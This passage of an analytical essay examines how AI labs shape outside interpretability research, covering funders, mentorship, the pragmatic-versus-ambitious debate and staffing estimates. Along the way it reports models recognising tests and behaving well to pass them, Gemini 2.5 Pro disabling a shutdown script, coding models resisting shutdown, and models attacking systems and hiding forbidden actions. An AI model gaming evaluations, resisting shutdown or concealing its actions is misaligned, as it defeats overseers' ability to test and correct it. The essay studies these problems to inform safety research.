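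The argument is most persuasive for organisations that evaluate or campaign against labs, because their findings can cost shareholders money. It is weaker for interpretability, where donors rarely gain anything from one method's success. The risk there is that donors will all make the same misjudgement. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, would welcome their efforts to improve an industry they know. They may understand interpretability better than most philanthropists, but they will know their own lab's methods best.

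### Public money

Government funders don't own shares in Anthropic, and they can pay for things that a single grantee couldn't easily build. The US National Science Foundation supports the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by David Bau at Northeastern University. NDIF runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers examine and change the models' activations remotely. This helps academics who lack computing power, without committing them to SAEs, probes or any other method.

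However, public and philanthropic money often support the same people. Open Philanthropy had funded Bau's research on language models. In March 2026, Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs announced a joint competition on detecting lies in their *Red Team* call. Red teams would create sets of true and false statements by language models, and blue teams would build detectors without knowing which lies they would face. A red team could earn $25,000, plus up to $2,000 for computing.

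The organisers count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. For example, a model that sees its code fail a test and then tells the user that the code works is probably lying. To find out what a model believes, the organisers check whether it answers consistently when nothing in the conversation pushes it to lie.

The competition tests how much access to a model's internals improves lie detection beyond what a detector can learn from the model's words alone. Outsiders need an answer because much interpretability research is based on the assumption that this access helps. The competition builds on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote Liars' Bench with three co-authors, so a lab researcher helped create the dataset behind a competition that a philanthropy and a publicly funded facility are running.

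Labs sometimes join such partnerships directly. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* page describes a 2026 funding call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The call offered up to $1 million for research on the risks of large numbers of AI agents interacting. Few interpretability projects would fit, but anyone who applied for the UK agency's money was also applying to Google DeepMind.

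## December 2025 to December 2026: labs call for practical safety work

Funders were already asking for practical interpretability research in early 2025, when Open Philanthropy told applicants to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as prompting. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer entire networks. It now chose problems that it thought people had to solve to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans at most tasks) turn out well. The team called on researchers "both in industry and academia" who shared that goal to join in.

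Nanda, Conmy, Josh Engels and five others wrote the post, which advised outside researchers. Engels had recently been an outside researcher himself, when he tested SAE probes in Nanda's MATS stream.

### Why the team changed course

One reason was that models had become more interesting to study. By late 2025 they sometimes faked good behaviour, cheated on tasks or noticed when someone was testing them, so researchers could investigate problems that had been hypothetical. Researchers could also train a "model organism", a model with a known flaw such as a hidden goal, and test whether their methods could find it.

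The team was also disappointed with ambitious interpretability, including its own work. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate, so the experiment understates what the component does. A modern model may also write pages of reasoning and use several tools before it answers, which leaves far more to explain than a single predicted word. The team suspected that networks combine readable structure, which drives their main behaviour and accounted for the team's successes, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb.

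Nanda had already argued in the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several, but that people should be more pragmatic about its likely impact. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

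The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to make the model less aware of being tested. In their most effective method, they made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran.

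With this change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for this sort of abstract concept.

The 8% isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour, since the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of being tested. The subtraction could also have inflated the figure. If the vector contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, subtracting it might have caused some of the misbehaviour observed. Google DeepMind raised this possibility and thought it unlikely here. One way to check would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size, which should increase misbehaviour much less.

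Outside researchers couldn't have done this project because they have no access to Claude's activations. They can study something similar by fine-tuning an open model on invented documents until it behaves differently when it is being tested, as other researchers had already done.

### Proxy tasks, deadlines and simple methods

The same example shows how the team wants people to choose projects. A researcher starts with a way to make AGI go better, such as testing how well future models behave. They then pick a narrower goal that would help, which the team calls a North Star. In this example, the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when they are tested. Nobody can experiment on future models yet, so the researcher also needs a proxy task, which here is to find a current model that acts differently when tested and suppress the difference.

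A proxy task is useful only if success at it would convince the researcher that they had got closer to the North Star. Researchers can also over-optimize for the proxy. The post's example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly state their intention to lie. It would do well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss any model that deceived people strategically.

The team still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but sets a time limit on it. It tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working. The researcher then looks for a task where the new insight makes a difference, even one as modest as correctly predicting the result of an experiment. If they can't find one, the team suggests they usually move on or, if they want to continue, set one final deadline. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

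It also wants researchers to try the easiest methods first, even if the result no longer looks like interpretability. For example, in its own work on shutdown, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. When the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that what looked like self-protection was confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. After they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

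A team set on using SAEs might have spent months on this. The explanation may not cover other models, because another research group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind suspected that these models treated the script as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't look inside them to check.

### What the advice means for outsiders

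The post argues that simple methods are especially useful outside the labs because they need less computing power and engineering, which is true of prompts and small probes. But the team also prefers research on recent, capable models. It holds work on toy models, or on tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard because their quirks may not carry over to more capable models. In 2022 Nanda had told newcomers that many important problems needed only a small model and a free online notebook. Projects that follow that advice would now have to meet the higher standard.

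The team acknowledged that it had frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power, and that its advice mostly left out these advantages. It told readers that they knew their own circumstances better than it did.

Nanda presented the argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post appeared. The argument reaches outsiders more directly through his MATS stream, because applicants know he will judge their choice of problem.

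| | Nanda's teaching, 2022 to early 2024 | Nanda's stream, Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical problems | Circuits in small models, overlapping features | Detecting deception, explaining a worrying action, stopping models from noticing tests |
| Typical methods | Tracing and editing a model's internals | Internals, or reading and editing a model's written reasoning |
| Reading or approach | Three Anthropic papers and a circuit study | Work back from what AGI safety will need |

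MATS says that Nanda now does less basic science and more "model biology" (the study of how particular behaviours arise), as well as more work on practical uses such as monitoring. These are large changes, but they mostly came before the post. Nanda's views began to shift in mid-2024, and by early 2025 his fellows had compared SAEs with simpler probes and studied models' written reasoning without using their internals. People who worked closely with him had therefore learned of his new views before the post made them public.

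It is hard to tell from fellows' 2026 research whether the advice spread, because there seems to be no public breakdown of it by approach, and the two projects that Anthropic included in its *Circuits Updates* that year came from its own fellowship, not from Nanda's stream. Both projects improved tools for reading a model's internals. One was a new kind of SAE, and the other, led by Kola Ayonrinde with Lindsey as co-author, improved the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had recently introduced to read the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

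A Jacobian records how much each output of a calculation would change if someone slightly changed each input. The original lens averages Jacobians from many positions in a text and gives them all equal weight, so noisy positions spoil the average. Ayonrinde's version sorts activations into clusters, computes an average *J* for each cluster *c*, and learns how much weight *w* to give it:

J = Σ w(c)·J(c)

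In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The new lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and Ayonrinde released it with code and an online demonstration. The project partly fits the pragmatic approach because it compares tools on a measurable task. But that task is about understanding the model, and the project started from a lab's method rather than a safety problem. It is better evidence that fellows extend their hosts' methods than that they follow Google DeepMind's advice.

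### Does putting impact first discourage discovery?

The post drew plenty of disagreement. One critic argued in the comments that researchers who keep asking how their work will help are less likely to discover anything important. Newton and Darwin, the critic argued, could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories. If they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else.

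The post had anticipated this objection and acknowledged that it might be right. Its authors disagreed about how much undirected research the field needed, but agreed that some people should do it. They expected too many people to choose it anyway, because researchers find it so appealing. The post also noted that a two-week deadline doesn't require someone to give up a hard problem, since they can try several approaches to it.

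A defender of the post added that most progress comes from incremental work. The critic replied that incremental safety work can also be useless or harmful, and that only work aimed at deeper principles is reliably good. The defender accepted that any one project might backfire but thought that such work reduced risk on average. By then they were arguing about AI safety as a whole. The team's advice is sound for most people if practical measures can prevent a catastrophe without anyone fully understanding the models, but if they can't, it draws people away from the research that might.

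The authors' claim that the field has too little pragmatic research is harder to defend, because they admitted they found it difficult to tell how many people were really pursuing ambitious interpretability. They also meant their advice for the "marginal" researcher, the next person deciding what to do, but everyone in the field could read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 researchers do ambitious work and the ideal number is 50. If 60% of the 70 take the advice, 42 leave and 28 remain, which is further from the ideal than before. The authors could reasonably expect most people to ignore a blog post, but they had less reason to expect that of people who wanted a place in Nanda's stream.

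### Do metrics displace understanding?

Another criticism is that proxy tasks encourage people to improve a score without learning how the model works. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to "moving the metric". Yogesh is especially wary of tools that turn a model's activations into text, since the text may describe thoughts the model did not have. In a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, yogesh also grants that pragmatic work is neither useless nor incoherent, and asks only that researchers be honest about which goal they pursue.

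Google DeepMind had partly answered this in its post, arguing that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. A team could hardly find the goal without learning something true about the model. However, the teams had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search could reveal much of the answer. Google DeepMind acknowledges this in the post and doubts that the same method would work on a model whose goals nobody had deliberately trained into it.

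SAE researchers had also tried to improve a metric, reconstruction error, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let them do. A task with a practical outcome is a better metric, though it can't show whether a method will still work on a very different model.

### Did the field defer to a few people?

A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course publicly when most people would do so quietly. The sceptic also argued that the outcome had been foreseeable, and that ambitious interpretability had dominated for years because the safety community revered a few supposed geniuses, Olah in particular. Many readers disagreed. One commenter defended admiration as a source of motivation, and another argued that some people have far more impact than others, so it can make sense to pay them extra attention.

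The early spread of Olah's programme partly supports the sceptic's view, but the programme also attracted people through its clear results and beginner-friendly problems, which had little to do with deference.

The post's acknowledgements complicate the charge further. They include thanks to people who had made similar arguments earlier, among them Stephen Casper, who had criticised the field from MIT, and Chris Potts, whose Stanford benchmark had shown SAEs performing poorly. Ideas had therefore also passed from outsiders to the lab. Nobody seems to have counted how many outsiders ignored Casper in 2023 but changed their minds for Nanda in 2025. Any who did would be a good example of deference, even if Nanda's advice was better than what they had been doing before.

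The authors also considered whether they had changed course because they needed to prove themselves useful to Google. They said they hadn't, that the company gave them a lot of autonomy, and that people outside AI companies had reached similar conclusions. The outsiders' agreement is better evidence than the authors' own assurance. But practical monitoring research does help a company that sells AI models, so the team had less need than most to choose between its employer's interests and its own judgement.

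### Leo Gao's case for ambitious interpretability

Within a week, Leo Gao of OpenAI made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wants to understand networks fully, for two reasons. First, understanding makes problems much easier to diagnose. A programmer can add print statements to faulty software and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Second, AGI will probably be very different from today's models, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working.

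Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks good feedback. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use the explanation alone to predict when the feature should be active, replace the model's real activations with those predictions, and measure how much its performance drops. They can test a circuit by disrupting the rest of the network. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests Gao could think of, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder. This can discourage researchers from using harder tests, because a result that passes one may look no more impressive than an older result. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

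Gao's team made real progress over the 2022 circuit study that Conmy co-authored. That study needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,536 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. They also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value across all the model's training data.

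But the older study explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones with very few connections so that people could read them. Neurons picked at random from those models are also much less readable than the ones in the chosen circuits. In the near term, Gao hopes to build a readable model as good as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. It would be far less capable than a frontier model, but it might reveal patterns that help researchers read the next frontier model.

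One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was impossible because no person could hold that much detail in their head. The commenter asked how Gao's approach differed from pragmatic interpretability if Gao would settle for reliable answers to particular questions. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that training a model until a probe stops detecting deception may make the model honest, or may teach it to hide its deception from the probe. People who understood how the deception arose, this commenter argued, would have a better chance of removing the cause.

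Gao told readers that this was a personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. The company's 2026 fellowship didn't name interpretability as a priority. Still, an outsider looking for guidance in December 2025 could find prominent lab researchers giving opposite advice. Nanda and Lindsey were on good terms with Gao, and both commented on the draft.

### An ambitious claim from outside the labs

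Nick Cammarata, who worked on the Circuits articles at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since made an even more optimistic argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata proposes that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had seemed full of neurons that each had several unrelated meanings. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. Ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data.

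Cammarata adds that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, they could study those neurons directly, without first training an SAE. A 2026 conference paper had reached a compatible result for circuits in language models. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and even if the neurons are understandable, a network could combine them in ways that nobody can follow. But if the hypothesis holds up, many outside researchers spent years on a solution to a problem that a lab team had misdiagnosed. Cammarata helped make that diagnosis and admits to having believed it.

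The essay has attracted attention from OpenAI's leadership. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that chief executive Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A purchase would give ambitious interpretability more money and make one of the best-equipped outside groups part of a frontier lab.

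### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team worked on both kinds of research during 2026. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that puts a model's activations into words. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a written description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover *h* from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered version, *ĥ*, as close to the original as possible:

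h → description → ĥ

The design resembles an SAE's, with a passage of text in place of a list of features. Kantamneni, who as a fellow in Nanda's stream had found little practical advantage in SAEs, was one of the paper's three lead authors. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, which is close to yogesh's worry about invented thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and checked their case studies with other methods. They also released versions for popular open models, so outsiders can look for errors.

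In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) returned to the older hope of reading a network like a computer program in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a single-layer model in which some connections between features seem to be accidental by-products of superposition. These connections make the network appear to perform calculations that it never uses. If researchers could identify and remove them, the remaining connections might be the circuits the network actually learned. Google DeepMind would ask researchers to justify this kind of small-model work carefully.

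On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had historically tried mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts, but over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Most of its effort would now go into catching misbehaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It would also continue some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

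Anthropic's reasons overlapped with Google DeepMind's but had become more urgent because Claude and other models had recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they did this, and might be able to find out by studying the models' internals.

Lindsey was also worried that models' written reasoning was becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, and OpenAI had found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem for Google DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method. Reading Gemini's reasoning had been enough to solve the shutdown puzzle in 2025, but this would fail on a model whose written reasoning didn't show its confusion.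 Pragmatic researchers may therefore need to examine activations more often, and outsiders can't do that with the closed models whose behaviour worries Lindsey most.

Lindsey reported that new methods for turning activations into text were proving tractable and that Anthropic already monitored its models with tools based on them, but that the methods weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

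Outside researchers seem to have published almost no reaction in the first two days after the announcement, and it is too soon to see any effect on mentoring or grants. Lindsey dates the shift behind the announcement to the past year, and Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects that fellows choose from, so the shift may already have affected fellows. The announcement itself could first affect projects pitched in 2027. A fellow who began a four-month project in January would finish in May, and any paper would probably come later.

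## What the evidence shows about independence and range of methods

Labs could reduce the independence of outside interpretability research by making it hard for outsiders to publish findings the labs would dislike. They could also narrow its range of methods by drawing so many people to a few methods that the field neglects the rest.

A lack of independence and a narrow range of methods can occur separately. In 2024 outsiders were free to criticise sparse autoencoders, and some did, but some junior researchers didn't know that alternatives existed. A lab could also fund very different lines of research and still block any paper that made its products look unsafe.

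### Criticising a method and criticising a model

Outsiders do criticise labs' methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists five critiques of SAE research and eight critiques of attempts to reverse-engineer networks. Nanda or his team wrote two of those eight.

Evidence that a commercial model secretly deceives its users could seriously harm the company that makes it, whereas a critique of an interpretability method rarely does. Outside researchers can't look for such evidence in a closed model's activations and can only test its behaviour. At present, this lack of access probably limits their independence more than lab funding does.

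Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several other ways that companies influence research without committing fraud, such as burying internal findings. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta said that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. AI labs could also bury their own interpretability findings, since scientists at technology companies generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish.

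Companies can also choose to publish only their successes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research showing that a measure against hate speech failed or made things worse. Interpretability has a better record, because Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with SAEs. But it is easier to admit that a research method failed than that a product does harm.

Choices about a study's design can also favour one result. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) to measure benefits to users' well-being. Studies of Facebook's effects on the 2020 US election, in which Meta collaborated, used a stricter standard. They found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, but correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. In interpretability,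 the most important choice is often the baseline. SAEs looked promising until people compared them with well-built probes, though researchers can choose a weak baseline without a commercial motive.

Companies sometimes fund sound research that draws attention away from their products. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about Anthropic. They argue that the company promoted interpretability but didn't invest proportionately in research on safeguards for models already in use. At about the same time, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. However, they don't measure that investment, and they know about the misuse because Anthropic published it.

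### What studies of company funding measured

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, public bodies or nonprofits funded about 51%, and the rest acknowledged no funding.

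Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Those percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each.) By that measure, a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893, so the medians are a fairer comparison.

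Funding type explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between individual papers. That share is the square of the correlation between funding type and citations, which was 0.133. The paper gives 13.3%, which is apparently the correlation left unsquared.

The paper's full title also refers to "greater insularity", but the evidence for this is thin. Gnewuch and colleagues calculated

insularity = share of a group's citations that go to its own kind − average share that all groups give to that kind

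Company-funded papers scored 2%. Papers with other funding and papers with none both scored higher, so they favoured their own kind more.

Company-funded papers cited slightly newer work than unfunded papers, with an average age of 4.79 years compared with 5.03. This three-month gap is far too small to explain why early mechanistic interpretability researchers overlooked about five years of academic work.

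These results carry over poorly to interpretability. They stop in 2022, before most of the field's growth, and leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, as well as the forums where much of the early work appeared. They also count only money that authors acknowledge. If Coefficient Giving pays a MATS fellow and a Google DeepMind researcher supervises the project, the paper counts as having no company funding, although the supervisor may have chosen the topic.

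Results can vary widely depending on which ties researchers count. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted financial ties of any kind. It found that 59% of papers in top journals on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with such ties to a big technology company.

### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues compared research topics, not funding. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies or six US universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, of which 795 were academic and 383 corporate.

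The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Academics did much more of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues counted 53 academic papers on misinformation and 8 corporate ones, after dividing credit for jointly written papers. That is a ratio of almost 7 to 1, while the ratio for generative AI as a whole was about 2.3 to 1.

This is some evidence that academics at leading universities don't simply copy companies' topics. But companies' generative AI papers got more attention, averaging 78 citations compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Even after allowing for topic, a corporate paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

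Interpretability was one of eight safety categories, and each paper could belong to only one, so a study that used probes to detect deception might have been classified as alignment. The sample also omits Northeastern University and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research, which matter much more in interpretability than in AI generally. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, whereas lab researchers often co-author interpretability papers with the outsiders they mentor.

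Academic supervisors can also restrict what people study. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about research with human participants and interviewed 17. One interviewee's mentors opposed such research. Another, a doctoral student, planned to include the subjects they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. On a scale from 0 to 4, survey respondents rated lack of time (2.6) and money (2.3) as much greater barriers than the effect on their careers (0.93).

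The study isn't about interpretability, and people interested in human research were more likely to agree to an interview. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a student would have more freedom under a professor than under a lab mentor. The student's disguised thesis also shows why published papers are an incomplete record of pressure from supervisors, and nobody can count the projects that people abandoned or never proposed.

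### How many approaches the field is trying

Arb Research estimated how many full-time staff worked on each approach to AI safety and listed the funders. The table covers all 14 of Arb's interpretability entries. The shares use the midpoint of each estimated staff range, and the midpoints add up to 659 people.

| Approach | Full-time staff | Rough share | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 23% | None listed |
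| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 | 11% | "Everyone, roughly", including frontier labs |
| Monitoring concepts, often with probes | 50–100 | 11% | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 20–100 | 9% | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic |
| Data attribution (tracing behaviour to training data) | 30–60 | 7% | Academic groups |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 7% | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academic groups |
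| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 7% | None listed |
| Extracting hidden knowledge | 20–40 | 5% | Open Philanthropy, Anthropic, NSF, academic grants |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 5% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving |
| Developmental interpretability | 10–50 | 5% | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Geometry of representations | 10–50 | 5% | Academic groups, Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving |
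| Model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning) | 10–30 | 3% | Academic groups, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Causal abstraction | 10–30 | 3% | Academic groups, Google DeepMind, Goodfire |
| Human inductive biases (comparing how people and models learn) | 4 | 1% | Google DeepMind, academic groups |

These figures are very rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says its staff aren't specialists in most of them. The true total could be from 384 to 934 even if every range is right, and it may count some people more than once, as Nanda's name appears under five approaches. The entries for pragmatic and "other" interpretability have the same staff estimate and the same ten names, so Arb Research may have copied one from the other. Coefficient Giving, which appears in the table, also paid for the review.

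One way to summarise the range is to calculate how many equally popular approaches would be just as concentrated. If *s* is each approach's share of staff, then

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of s²)

Four approaches with 25% each would give 4. The estimates in the table give about 9, which suggests a fairly varied field.

But SAEs, concept monitors, steering, many lie detectors and much of the work on hidden knowledge all assume that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations, one of the claims Olah's team made in *Zoom In*. If that assumption is badly wrong, they could all fail. Counting those five entries as a single approach gives it 41% of the staff and cuts the effective number of approaches to about 4.

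Counting papers would make the field look more focused on SAEs than staff estimates do. Sparse coding has about 11% of the estimated staff but 22% of the outputs listed under the 14 approaches (44 of 202). People can produce SAE papers relatively quickly because a new design only has to beat an existing score.

Nine of the approaches, with 54% of the estimated staff, list a frontier lab among their funders. Another 16% of staff work on approaches that list only other funders, and the remaining 30% on approaches that list no funders. The staff estimates include lab employees, so the 54% is not the share of outside researchers whom labs fund. The 16% may be too high, because data attribution lists only academic funders but its first named researcher, Roger Grosse, also appears in the review's list of people at Anthropic.

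Of the 12 entries that specify funders, six list Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name, and six list Anthropic. Four entries list both, so researchers on those approaches may have more than one possible funder but little variety of opinion among those funders.

### Who wrote the field's shared agenda

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, is the closest thing the field has to a shared agenda. Its 29 authors gave these affiliations:

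| Affiliation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit or independent group | 13 | 45% |
| University | 9 | 31% |
| Frontier lab | 5 | 17% |
| Start-up | 2 | 7% |

Five authors were at frontier labs, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, though one of the Anthropic authors had done the work before joining. Six authors, including both lead authors, were at Apollo Research, which combined everyone's views into one document on behalf of Schmidt Sciences. People outside the labs therefore wrote most of the agenda and controlled the final text.

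However, listed affiliations don't show past ties. Jesse Hoogland is listed under the nonprofit Timaeus, but he had been a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. A headcount also doesn't show whose ideas the others deferred to.

The review divides interpretability into three strands: designing models that people can read, explaining individual decisions, and finding the mechanisms that let a model solve a whole class of problems. It mostly covers the third. This is reasonable in a review with "mechanistic" in its title, but a funder or student who used it as a guide to all interpretability would learn much less about the other two.

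### Approaches with and without lab support

Researchers still use causal abstraction, although it has never been the labs' favourite method. In this method, a researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be using, matches its steps to parts of the network, and tests the match by changing those parts. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher thinks it adds the first two before the third. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and then on 4 + 5 + 6. They copy the activity that should represent 4 + 5 = 9 from the second run into the first. If they are right, the network will answer 12 instead of 6, because it now adds 9 and 3.

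Arb Research lists Chris Potts, a Stanford critic of SAEs, among the researchers working on this approach. The approach gets some of its funding from Google DeepMind and Goodfire, so it isn't independent of companies, but it has stayed small, with 10 to 30 people.

Developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form in a network during training, is a clearer example of research that has survived without lab money. Arb Research lists 14 outputs and three funders for it, all three of which make or arrange philanthropic grants. Even so, Hoogland became interested in it through Hubinger's MATS stream.

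Academic probing research began before labs took much interest in it. No one seems to have counted its funders separately, but Gnewuch and colleagues found that about 64% of papers at language-processing conferences in general had funding. That includes 11% with company money, so roughly 53% relied on public bodies or nonprofits. Public money helped sustain probing research, and labs later adopted probes to monitor their own models.

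It is harder to find an approach that researchers abandoned because labs rejected it, partly because abandoned research leaves few traces. Google DeepMind's team stopped supporting SAEs, but in late 2025 an estimated 50 to 100 people still worked on them, and almost every kind of funder still supported them.

Labs can widen the range of methods as well as narrow it, especially when they disagree with funders or with each other. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy discouraged proposals for research on building more readable models, but by the end of that year Leo Gao's team at OpenAI was pursuing a version of the idea.

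### When concentration helps

It helps when many people use one method, because they can share software and compare results. They are also more likely to find its flaws, as several groups did with SAEs. Methods that labs care about also have a better chance of being used on models that people use. Anthropic's researchers could alter Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations before its release, but outside researchers had no access to them.

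How much variety is worth sacrificing for these advantages depends largely on how many people an approach needs. **The numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose ten teams can choose among ten approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working. If one team is enough to develop an approach, spreading out gives a much better chance that at least one will work:

All on one approach: 10%

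One on each: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If each approach needs five teams, spreading teams more thinly than that achieves nothing. The best plan is then to pursue two approaches, which gives a 19% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.9²).

Small groups can do some interpretability research, such as testing a probe or a causal abstraction on an open model. Nanda and four co-authors, for example, worked out how a tiny network did modular addition. Tracing circuits in large models, however, required Anthropic's engineers, expensive transcoders and then help from several other organisations. Concentrating resources makes sense for such tools, but it is a poor reason to give up cheaper methods, since the field can fund a dozen small teams working on unfashionable ideas for the price of one large project.

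Universities are an obvious place for those teams. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities can't compete with companies at the technological frontier and should instead concentrate on judging research, keeping it reproducible and acting as a counterweight to private interests. That advice only partly fits interpretability, because academics can develop new methods on open models, as they did with probes, but often can't check a lab's findings about a closed model.

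### Safeguards that people have tried

| Safeguard | Has anyone tried it? | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|
| Selection boards | Yes, at MATS and the Alignment Project | Members may have ties to labs or applicants |
| Several funders | Yes, but often with one dominant funder | Funders may share advisers and opinions |
| Disclosure | Partly | Papers may not reveal who proposed the project |
| Rights to publish | Partly | Terms vary and are often unavailable to applicants |
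| Grants reserved for dissenting approaches | Apparently not in interpretability | Funders would have to define dissent |

Selection boards have the longest record. Interpretability's share of MATS fell after the programme introduced an advisory board, so a board can change the mix of topics. But to limit labs' influence, a board would need to balance mentors' employers as well as their fields. Nobody seems to have tested whether research chosen by a board is better or more varied than research chosen by a single funder.

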